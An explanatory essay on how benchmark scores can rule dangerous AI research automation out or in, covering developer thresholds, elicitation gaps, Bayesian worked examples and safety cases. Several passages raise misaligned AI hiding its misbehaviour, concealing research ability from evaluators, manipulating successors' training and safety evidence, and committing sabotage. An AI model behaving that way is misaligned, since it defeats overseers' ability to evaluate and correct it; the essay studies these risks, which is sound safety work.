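# Ruling out and ruling in dangerous AI research automation from benchmark scores

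## AI research automation, the thresholds set for it, and the tests used

AI research automation, also called AI R&D automation, means AI systems doing, or greatly speeding up, the work of developing better AI systems. It ranges from a model suggesting hypotheses to a human researcher to teams of AI systems carrying whole projects from idea to result. The leading AI companies are working towards this. They also name it in their safety frameworks, which are published documents that set out which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards. To judge how close a model is to automating AI research, they have often used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

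### Why it counts as a danger

Speeding up AI research hurts nobody by itself, unlike other AI abilities that worry the companies, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The danger is that other things that need to keep pace with AI may fall behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that yield more capable systems, which then find further improvements. Companies could run as many copies of an automated researcher as the available chips allow, in parallel and around the clock. A shortage of compute (the processing power used for experiments and training) might slow the loop, as might the difficulty of fitting AI into real organisations. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the empirical evidence is limited, but they think at least some speed-up is plausible.

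Safeguards could then arrive too late. Safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure. A system that hides its misbehaviour can make failed safety research look like a success. Governments and employers already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and faster research would not necessarily shorten that time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a similar reason when it first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it was concerned about rapid and unpredictable advances "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks".

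Automating AI research could also affect how well people oversee it. Chan and colleagues describe an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. Automation widens the gap if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can review, or if researchers lose the close knowledge of their own systems that lets them spot errors. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human staff would not accept. Anthropic also raises the possibility that misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals their developers did not intend, might use their place inside an AI company to manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence people use to judge their safety. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes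 a September 2026 post in which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", but warned that without safeguards it could outpace human understanding and supervision.

### The stages of a research project

Suppose a team suspects that its model would get better at mathematics if it were trained on the same data in a different order. The team first has to choose this question over others. It then designs an experiment, deciding what to compare and which result would count as a success. Next it allocates its limited compute, choosing which experiments to run, at what scale and for how long. A trial on a small model takes less compute, but the finding may not hold for a large one, and even a small trial uses chips that other projects need. The team then writes the code and runs the experiment. For a large training run, this means spreading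 the work over many machines, watching for signs of failure and intervening during the run. The team interprets the results and asks whether the gain is real or a fluke. Finally, it decides whether to scale the idea up, drop it, or start again with a better question.

Chan and colleagues divide the same work into four stages: generating and prioritising ideas, designing experiments (which includes coding), running them, and analysing the results. They have no separate stage for compute allocation. It should have one, because scarce compute could hold back the feedback loop, and a system might write excellent code but use the chips on the wrong experiments. The finer division also makes it easier to see where there is little evidence. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mainly concern software engineering and have much less to do with generating and prioritising ideas.

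### What the developers have written

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a fuller safety argument. Anthropic had two for AI research from March 2025 until early 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the lower one, AI R&D-4, as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. The higher one, AI R&D-5, was "The ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling means the combined growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency.

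Reaching AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to meet a security standard it called ASL-3 and to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. AI R&D-5 called for at least the next standard, ASL-4, which would protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft by states. Anthropic could rule out both levels without testing research ability directly, by showing that a model did badly enough on coding tests to fall short of an easier checkpoint, the ability to perform "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" on its own. Passing that checkpoint would not show that a model had reached either level.

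Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the entire earlier policy. The new standard, quoted in Anthropic's public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found this ambiguous because it could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1 in April. The choice matters because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

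The most recent wording is that of version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. The threshold now covers models able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams" in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research. It will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

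1. Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five.
2. In the company's words, "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, so that the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly scale-up. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the effective scale-up is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold scale-up. The doubling must hold against both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen, without such contributions, over at least three model generations.

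The July revision added the second baseline. Anthropic had considered a case in which overall progress was steady or slowing, yet dramatically faster than it would have been without advanced AI tools. It decided that this case would not count, since the trend might simply continue. A company could therefore owe much of its progress to automated research and still not meet the second condition, as long as its overall progress did not speed up. Anthropic says it means to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

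The replacement test has also changed, from replacing one entry-level researcher to replacing the entire research staff. The same policy has a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. This threshold applies to less capable models and calls for an argument that they will not commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic also now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

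*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the other two large developers' wording on the speed of progress. Under AI self-improvement, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes a model "causing a generational model improvement" (its example is the step from one of OpenAI's reasoning models to the next) "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". Wall-clock time is elapsed time, and OpenAI gives four weeks as an example. The pace would have to continue "sustainably for several months". This wording may change, since OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Much of the document dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

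Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets a vaguer threshold for machine learning research. A model meets it if the model "has been used to accelerate AI development", resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating ...". The framework gives no figure for "substantially".

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, uses its own working definition of the danger in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. The definition covers "AI systems speeding up AI researchers by >10X" compared with researchers who have no AI help, or otherwise setting off a rapid intelligence explosion. If reviewing, correcting and understanding the AI's code takes an engineer more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken, the speed-up on that work stays below tenfold however fast the AI is. METR concludes that a tenfold speed-up would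 probably require close to full automation of engineering, with very little human checking.

| Threshold | Condition | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (to February 2026) | Automates an entry-level remote researcher | Replacing a worker |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (to February 2026) | Dramatically accelerates effective scaling | Pace of progress |
| Anthropic, July 2026, first case | Substitutes for all research scientists and engineers | Replacing workers |
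| Anthropic, July 2026, second case | Doubles the rate of progress, plausibly through automation | Pace of progress |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Pace of progress |
| METR, working definition | Researchers work more than ten times faster | Speed of workers |

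An evaluator could in principle test a threshold about replacing a worker by giving the model that worker's job. A threshold about the pace of progress is harder to test, because pace is measured across a whole company over months and depends on budgets and staff as well as on any one model. Google DeepMind's threshold is harder still, because it refers to what a model "has been used" to do, which can't be known before anyone has used it. A benchmark score for a new model is therefore indirect evidence on most of these thresholds. Anthropic says that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one.

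### A proposal for a common threshold

Because the companies' thresholds differ, outsiders struggle to compare them or to check whether a company has crossed its own. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a shared minimum threshold, which is met when a model causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

These numbers come from a calculation showing that Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up can amount to the same thing. If capability normally grows exponentially at a yearly rate *r*, a developer that spends one year at double that rate ends up ahead of the normal path by a factor of e^(2*r* − *r*), or e^*r*. A developer that spends *m* months at five times the rate ends up ahead by a factor of e^(4*r* × *m*/12), or e^(*r* × *m*/3). The two leads are equal when *m* is three, which is a fair reading of OpenAI's "several months".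 Linear growth gives the same answer. Google DeepMind does not define "substantially", so the word is compatible with almost any number.

Anterola and colleagues would measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI. An auditor would take the gain in score between a company's latest frontier model and one at least three months older, divide it by the time between them, and compare the result with the company's trend over a fixed past period. The period has to be fixed because steady acceleration would otherwise raise the baseline and go undetected. Anterola and colleagues put Anthropic's baseline at about 16 points a year, so crossing the threshold would take a gain of roughly 20 points in three months.

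One advantage of the proposal is that an outsider could carry it out. It also requires less of benchmarks than usual, because the index has to track how fast capabilities change, even if it doesn't measure them fully. But the equivalence holds only for the total lead. A developer that gains this lead in three months instead of a year leaves everyone else a quarter of the time to react. The derivation also starts from Anthropic's April wording and omits the second baseline that Anthropic added in July.

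Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is backward-looking, since the developer made the gain seen in a new model before that model was available to help. They also acknowledge that a larger compute budget might cause a jump in the index, but reply that faster progress could merit extra safety measures whatever its cause. This policy is reasonable, though it means the threshold tracks the speed of progress rather than the automation of research.

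### The tests

Evaluators use three kinds of test. In a replication benchmark, an AI system must reproduce the results of an existing research paper. In tests of code optimisation, it receives a machine learning problem and must improve a measured quantity, such as a program's speed or a model's error, as much as it can. In tests of open-ended research, it receives a broad question and must choose its own approach to producing a worthwhile result. All of these are proxy tasks, which stand in for the activity of concern.

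The system under test is usually an agent, a model that works through many steps by running commands, reading the output and trying again. The software around the model, called a scaffold, makes this possible by supplying tools, memory and a working loop. The same model may do better in one scaffold than in another, so a score reflects the model and scaffold together. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, scaffolds, more compute, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

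Many evaluators report a time horizon instead of a plain score. METR first estimates how long skilled people need for each of its tasks, mostly by paying contractors to do them. Agents then attempt the tasks, 170 of them for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the human time that tasks require, and finds the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A stricter version uses 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that an agent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent itself may take more or less time. Most of METR's tasks are software tasks. Some come from RE-Bench, a suite of AI research problems where scoring well requires experimentation, skilled implementation and efficient use of compute.

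## What it means to rule a danger out or in

When a company tests a new model, it wants to know whether the model has reached a capability threshold. Ruling a danger out means showing with high confidence that the model is below the threshold, while ruling it in means showing with the same confidence that the model has reached it. These conclusions need different arguments, and a benchmark that supports one may be nearly useless for the other.

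### The argument for ruling out

Evaluators choose a cut-off score, T, and rule the capability out if a model scores below it. The cut-off is only a number on a test, not the capability threshold itself. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A model able to automate AI research would score at least T on this benchmark when tested at its best.
2. This model, tested at its best, scored below T.
3. Therefore this model cannot automate AI research.

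The argument is valid by modus tollens: if A, then B; not B; therefore not A. Anthropic's 2025 checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks relied on this form, on the assumption that any model able to do a researcher's job could also do those tasks.

Suppose instead that the model scores above T, and someone concludes that it can automate AI research. This conclusion doesn't follow from the first premise, which is that a model able to automate AI research would score above T. Logicians call the mistake affirming the consequent. Someone who can't run five kilometres can't run a marathon, but many people who can run five kilometres couldn't finish a marathon. Being able to run the shorter distance is necessary for running the longer one, but not sufficient. The same is probably true of coding skill and automated research, because a system must also choose questions, allocate compute and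 judge which results to trust.

To rule the danger in, evaluators need a different first premise, that a model *unable* to automate AI research would score below T. This doesn't follow from the rule-out argument. The test would have to be so demanding that only a model with the whole capability could pass. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded benchmarks used to test frontier models before release, described such a test in a 2025 call for proposals, which said that strong performance should be "compelling evidence of the capability to cause serious harm". Separate subtasks help distinguish between weak models, but a high score should require a model to work out which subtasks are necessary, understand how they relate and chain them together without supervision. The test should also include the hardest tasks the danger involves. Even then, Open Philanthropy expected that ruling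 a risk in would probably require further evidence gathered after a model's deployment. Ruling a danger out requires much less of the test, because one indispensable subtask is enough if the model really can't do it.

The words "at its best" matter because evaluators never observe a model's best score directly. They observe a score, *s*, that the model reached with a particular scaffold, prompt and number of attempts. The elicitation gap, *g*, is the difference between that score and the best the model could reach with better elicitation. The second premise is therefore true only if *s* + *g* < T. Elicitation doesn't have to be perfect, but evaluators need a good reason to think the gap is smaller than the distance to the cut-off. If the cut-off is 50% and the model scores 20%, the premise is true as long as the gap is less than 30 points.

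A valid argument can still have false premises. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. Two of these assumptions, that the proxy tasks are valid and that elicitation was adequate, correspond to the premises above. An evaluator who is 95% sure of each premise can derive only 90% confidence in the conclusion, because the two 5% chances of error may not overlap, in which case they add up to 10%.

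### Two steps between a score and a danger

People who write about AI testing make two claims that seem to conflict. One is that a pass is more informative than a fail, because tests can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. The other is that a fail is more informative, because a model that fails is probably safe, while a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Both claims can be correct, because the first is about inferring an ability at the tested task from a score, and the second is about inferring danger from that ability.

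Success on a benchmark is stronger evidence about a model's ability at a task than failure is. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that keeps solving a kind of problem meets this definition, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been held back by a bad prompt or a scaffold without the right tool.

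When evaluators use an AI system's performance on a task to judge whether it is dangerous, failure is stronger evidence than success. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example from biology. Evaluators cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon with the system's help, but they can check whether the system helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. If the system really can't help with the test, it is unlikely to be much use in a laboratory. But a system that can help with the test may still be unable to help with the laboratory work.

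In computer security, many systems have passed the benchmarks used as a proxy for danger. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of additional training and human expertise. Yet he thought the field was "very far away from measuring" whether such a system could do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater's company sells more demanding tests, so he has an interest in saying this. But his complaint is about what the benchmarks measure, and it applies however dangerous the agents are. Chan and colleagues similarly worry that benchmark results may not reflect how much AI research is automated in practice.

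To rule a danger out, evaluators must first show that a low score reflects a real inability, which is difficult. If they manage it, they can conclude with some confidence that the danger is absent. Ruling a danger in is harder at the second step. A high score establishes that the model can do the task, but not that it is dangerous. In both cases, a strong inference at one step can't make up for a weak one at the other. For example, a model that lacks an indispensable skill cannot automate research, but a model that has the skill and failed to show it might.

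### Whether a test can ever set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators cannot infer from a low score that a model lacks an ability. A completed task "conclusively establishes" that a model has the ability, so tests give a lower bound on what a model can do. They give no upper bound because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could turn failure into success. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited 5% of one kind of software flaw in one benchmark. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several, a gain of at least 66 points, which would exceed most safety margins.

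They also make an argument that doesn't depend on scaffolds. Language models can learn from what they read while working on a task, which researchers call in-context learning. A model that has only some of the component skills of a dangerous task might acquire the others while doing it. Evaluators who test each skill separately, and see the model narrowly fail every test, could therefore be wrong to conclude that it can't do the whole task.

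In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) calls the view that tests give only a lower bound on capability "a commonplace of AI evaluation". Others state it less absolutely. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests "are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour", and the worst behaviour an assessment uncovers is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible. The phrase "not yet" leaves open that better tests could rule one out. Barnett and Thiergart think no improvement within the present approach would be enough.

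Lower bounds have limits too, because a success proves an ability at tasks like those in the test but not how far that ability extends. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard set, Barnett and Thiergart accept that it will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real problems don't come from that set. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) treat the same difficulty mathematically in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. Randomly sampled tests can establish a model's average performance on the kind of task sampled, whatever the model's internal workings. It is much harder to certify that a model is correct in every case, because all its errors may lie among untested cases. They prove that, for some broad classes of model, no practical number of tests can generally distinguish a perfect system from one with a few hidden errors.

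Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the most developed reply to the claim that evaluations can't establish upper bounds. It defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound, but the bound applies only to particular models in a particular deployment, and to one stated measure of risk, such as the number of hidden weaknesses that a model inserts into a company's code each month. Evaluators choose the measure, construct a similar or easier proxy task, get the best performance they can, and extrapolate conservatively to the real situation. They need to know only what the model could do in this deployment with the methods people have now, not what it might do with a scaffold that nobody has invented.

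For risks from human misuse, ruling out danger means comparing the skill and labour of the testers with those of the people who might misuse the model. A developer might hire a hundred full-time contractors to try to extract dangerous behaviour. Such a team probably outnumbers the lone terrorists it represents, and most of its members are probably more skilled. But it can't represent the whole machine-learning research community, so if anyone can download the model, the test can't set a lasting limit on the dangerous behaviour people could extract. If the model stays on the developer's own secure servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve.

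Barnett and Thiergart partly anticipate this reply. They agree that, for human misuse, evaluators need only find what attackers could find, so they could in principle provide assurance by searching better than attackers do. They doubt that current evaluations achieve this. They don't think this approach would work for a misaligned AI system acting on its own, because the system might use abilities that the evaluators never discovered.

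AI research automation doesn't fall neatly into either category. Usually, the people trying to draw out the ability are the developer's own researchers, who want the model to speed up their work, know it well, and have months to find better ways of using it. Evaluators therefore have to match what their colleagues will achieve while the claim is in force, which is a high but limited standard. Redwood Research adds that a model trying to hide its research ability in general would be working against many engineers whose job is to make models better at research. Hiding one narrow ability would be easier. Matching what colleagues achieve does not solve the problem of a misaligned system that conceals its skill until it can use it for its own ends.

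The reply also depends on a safety margin, because elicitation is never exact. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, examines "inability arguments", in which a developer argues that a system is safe because it is incapable of serious harm. They consider such arguments strong where the margin is large, as with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They consider them weak for more advanced systems, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities.

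A contribution to the online discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* proposes a rough way to estimate the elicitation gap. Developers train models intensively on tasks with answers that a program can check, which should bring out much of what the models can do on those tasks. Evaluators could then assume that, with better elicitation, a model would be equally good at messier tasks whose results are harder to check. This might overestimate some models' abilities, but that is the safer error when ruling out a danger. The estimate would still be too low if a model were better at some messy task than at anything in its training.

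Evaluators also have to decide how many failures are enough to rule a danger out. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model can't do something as a hypothesis test, in which evaluators use the number of trials and successes to judge whether the true success rate is below a stated safety level. A model with a success rate of 5% has a 0.95^*n* chance of failing *n* independent trials in a row, so it takes 59 straight failures to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that. For a rate of 1% it takes 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the policy claims made for them. More trials give a more precise success rate, but only for the scaffold used in the test, and the model might succeed more often with a better one.

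Companies did use benchmarks as upper bounds on what their models could do, and for some years this was reasonable because the models were far from dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), written by a member of METR's staff in a personal capacity, explains how this became harder. By early 2026, the best models could do all but a dozen or so of the tasks behind METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. An upper bound of more than a week of skilled work is not very reassuring. The author expected that by mid-2027, at the current pace, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

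Barnett and Thiergart are right that no series of failures proves inability. But safety frameworks need high confidence rather than proof, and Barnett and Thiergart say only that failure is not strong evidence "on its own". Evidence of good elicitation, together with a large margin, can strengthen the case for inability. The practical disagreement is then about how often a dangerous model would score low.

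### A worked example

Medicine has terms for this because many medical tests are better at ruling a disease out than ruling it in, or the reverse. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Here, a positive result is a score at or above T, and a "dangerous" model is one that can automate AI research. Sensitivity is then the share of dangerous models that score at or above T, and specificity is the share of harmless models that score below T.

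Neither figure gives the chance that a model is dangerous given its score, which is what evaluators care about. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, point out that a patient wants to know the chance of having the disease given the test result, and that this depends on how common the disease is. For a new model, the equivalent of the disease's prevalence is the prior probability, which is the chance, before anyone looks at the score, that the model is dangerous.

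The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that the prior probability is 5%, that a dangerous model scores low 2% of the time, and that a harmless model scores low 60% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of danger after a low score:

(0.05 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 0.2%

Of 10,000 such models, 500 are dangerous and 9,500 are harmless. Ten of the dangerous models and 5,700 of the harmless ones score low, so a low-scoring model has a 10 in 5,710 chance of being dangerous, which is less than a twentieth of the original 5%. The other 490 dangerous models and 3,800 harmless ones score high. A high score therefore only roughly doubles the probability of danger, to about 11%, and the model is still much more likely to be harmless.

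Two changes to the example show how each inference can fail. If poor elicitation makes dangerous models score low 30% of the time, 150 of them will be among the low scorers, and a low score only lowers the probability of danger from 5% to 2.6%. If instead models have improved so much that 95% of the harmless ones score high, a high score leaves the probability at about 5%. Evaluators call this saturation, meaning that scores are so high that the test no longer separates harmless models from dangerous ones.

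| Illustrative case | Dangerous models scoring low | Harmless models scoring low | Danger after a low score | Danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 2% | 60% | 0.2% | 11% |
| Poor elicitation | 30% | 60% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Saturated test | 2% | 5% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

The saturated test still has a sensitivity of 98%, but a model that scores low on it is ten times as likely to be dangerous as one that scores low on the original test. The medical mnemonic SNOUT (a Sensitive test, when Negative, rules OUT the disease) can therefore mislead. Baeyens and colleagues advise against using it because the strength of a negative result also depends on specificity and on the prior. A low score is reassuring only if harmless models get low scores much more often than dangerous ones do.

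A likelihood ratio makes this comparison by dividing the chance of a result in a dangerous model by its chance in a harmless one. For a low score on the original test, the ratio is 0.02/0.60, or about 0.03. On the scale that Baeyens and colleagues report, anything below 0.1 is strong evidence of absence. For a high score, the ratio is 0.98/0.40, or about 2.5, which is weak evidence of presence; strong evidence would need a ratio above 10. Poor elicitation raises the ratio for a low score to 0.5, which is at the edge of being useful. In the saturated case, the ratio for a high score is 1.03. Baeyens and colleagues calculate the same figure for the O'Brien test, a physical examination for a tear in the shoulder's cartilage, which means a positive result is almost no evidence of a tear.

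The probability that a model is dangerous after a test depends on the prior as well as the score. If a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous before the test, a low score on the original benchmark lowers that to about 3%, and a high score raises it to 71%. A low score may therefore be less reassuring for the next generation of models if their prior is higher, even if the benchmark's error rates stay the same. People who start from different priors can also disagree after seeing the same score. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this kind of disagreement among experts on AI research automation. Their forecasts come from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the argument, and an extreme scenario may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

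A more basic difficulty with borrowing from medicine is that evaluators have no models known to be able to automate AI research, so they cannot count how many of them score low. Doctors can measure sensitivity because they have patients known to have the disease, usually from a more reliable test. Evaluators instead have to argue for the 2% in the example from the two premises of the rule-out, that automated research requires the tested skill and that elicitation brought it out. Baeyens and colleagues also warn of spectrum bias, where a test looks more accurate than it is because the research sample leaves out mild or borderline cases. Evaluators risk the same mistake if they picture a dangerous model as a vastly capable one, because the dangerous model most likely to score below the cut-off is one that is only just capable enough to be dangerous.

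### Moving the cut-off

Evaluators can change the balance between the two errors by moving T, without changing the test itself. A lower cut-off makes it harder for a dangerous model to score low, so there are fewer false rule-outs, in which evaluators find that a model is below the threshold when it is not. But more harmless models end up above the cut-off. A higher cut-off clears more of the harmless models and more of the dangerous ones. These figures, again illustrative, keep the 5% prior:

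| Cut-off | Dangerous models scoring low | Harmless models scoring low | Danger after a low score | Danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.4% | 30% | 0.07% | 7% |
| Original | 2% | 60% | 0.2% | 11% |
| Higher | 20% | 90% | 1.2% | 30% |

Of the 10,000 models, 500 are dangerous and 9,500 are harmless. The lower cut-off misses 2 of the dangerous models and fails to clear 6,650 of the harmless ones. The higher cut-off misses 100 dangerous models and fails to clear 950 harmless ones. *Cognitive testing and the hazards of cut-offs* explains that, in tests for conditions such as dementia, the best cut-off depends on whether doctors want to find as many cases as possible for further investigation or to be sure that everyone who tests positive has the condition. For AI research automation, the choice depends on how serious each kind of error would be.

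Developers who want to avoid false rule-outs generally set the cut-off well below the score that would indicate danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the practice of leaving a safety buffer between the result that triggers action and the full capability threshold. The buffer makes a low score more reassuring, but a high score becomes less informative because a model can pass the cut-off while still far from dangerous.

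Ruling the danger in would require a much higher cut-off. To raise a 5% prior to 95%, a high score needs a likelihood ratio of 361. Even if the test still caught 98% of dangerous models, no more than about 26 of the 9,500 harmless ones could score above the cut-off. A cut-off that strict would probably miss many dangerous models, and if it missed half of them, the limit would fall to about 13 harmless ones. A score below such a cut-off would be poor evidence of safety. Evaluators who want to draw both conclusions from one benchmark therefore need two cut-offs, a low one for ruling the danger out and a high one for ruling it in. A score between the two supports neither conclusion.

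## Whether automated research requires the skill being tested

The rule-out assumes that a model able to automate AI research would score at least T on the benchmark. Without such a model to test, evaluators must show that the research requires the skill the benchmark measures, and that a model with enough of that skill to do the research would score at least T.

### From a risk to a cut-off score

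*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. This one is an inability argument, meant to hold even if the system had no safeguards.

Developers start from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the system helps someone without expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Developers should test at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities, because a system that fails at these is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. They then choose proxy tasks, such as puzzles in which the solver has to find a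 piece of text hidden in a vulnerable program. To set the cut-off, they need to know how non-experts and apprentices score without the system's help. If the system scores below the cut-off, they can reason from that result back through the risk models to the original claim.

At each step, the developers replace a claim that they can't check with one that they can, and they have to defend the replacement. According to Goemans and colleagues, the proxy tasks are adequate if failing them implies that the risk model is not a concern. Experiments and expert opinion can support that implication. Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the system does badly, and a total score might not reflect what the system can do when it combines its skills.

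The same steps carry over to AI research:

| Step | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No unacceptable cyber risk | No unacceptable risk from automated research |
| Risk model | A non-expert attacks infrastructure as well as an apprentice | The model does the whole job of an entry-level researcher |
| Proxy tasks | Puzzles about finding and exploiting flaws | Small research projects |
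| Cut-off | Based on the scores of non-experts and apprentices | Based on the scores of entry-level researchers |

One part of the template applies poorly to AI research. A model could probably speed up research more easily by helping existing researchers work faster than by doing a researcher's whole job, so evaluators who followed the template strictly would start by considering the model as an assistant.

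### What developers would have to declare

Under the rule that Barnett and Thiergart propose, outside experts would review each developer's stated assumptions, and development would have to stop if they found a justification inadequate. For a model that already exists, there are three assumptions:

1. The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous task.
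3. The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

Developers also test for precursors, which are abilities they expect to see before a dangerous one, and use the results to judge whether future models will be safe. This takes seven assumptions:

1. The evaluators have considered the ways in which the next models could cause harm.
2. The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursors.
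3. A model can't gain the dangerous ability without the precursors.
4. The evaluators have brought out the precursors in full.
5. The gap in training compute between the precursors and the dangerous ability is large enough for evaluators to notice the warning.
6. The evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable.
7. Their forecasts are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that the second assumption on the first list, that the dangerous task requires the tested skill, fails if there is an unanticipated way to do the task without it. They think developers might be able to justify the assumption for human misuse, if the developers understand the attack as well as the attackers do. They don't see how to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which might succeed by methods no human would use. AI research again falls between the two, because an AI company knows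 as well as anyone how people do AI research but much less about how an AI system might do it.

### Anthropic's second research suite

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 contains the clearest published attempt at a necessary test. It describes two internal test suites for the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned full automation of an entry-level researcher's work. In the first, the model has to improve machine learning code. The second consists of small research tasks, which Anthropic took from training materials for alignment research and from scaled-down versions of its researchers' past projects. The model can get partial credit on every task. Its final score is a weighted average, with more weight on tasks that are better made or cover more important research skills.

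Anthropic set a deliberately low cut-off of 0.6 on the second suite. It reasoned that a model unable to do "the bulk of these tasks" would fall short of what it expects from an entry-level researcher. A score below 0.6 would therefore rule out AI R&D-4, while a higher score would call for closer scrutiny. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.6124, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Both scores were too high to rule out AI R&D-4, but they didn't show that either model had reached it.

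The premise that automated research requires the skill being tested is plausible here because Anthropic's threshold is worded in terms of fully automating a job. A model that does this has to do the work, and these tasks are samples of the work. If the benchmark consisted of unrelated programming puzzles, one would have to argue separately that researchers need the skill of solving them. The low cut-off also allows for some tasks that a competent researcher could fail.

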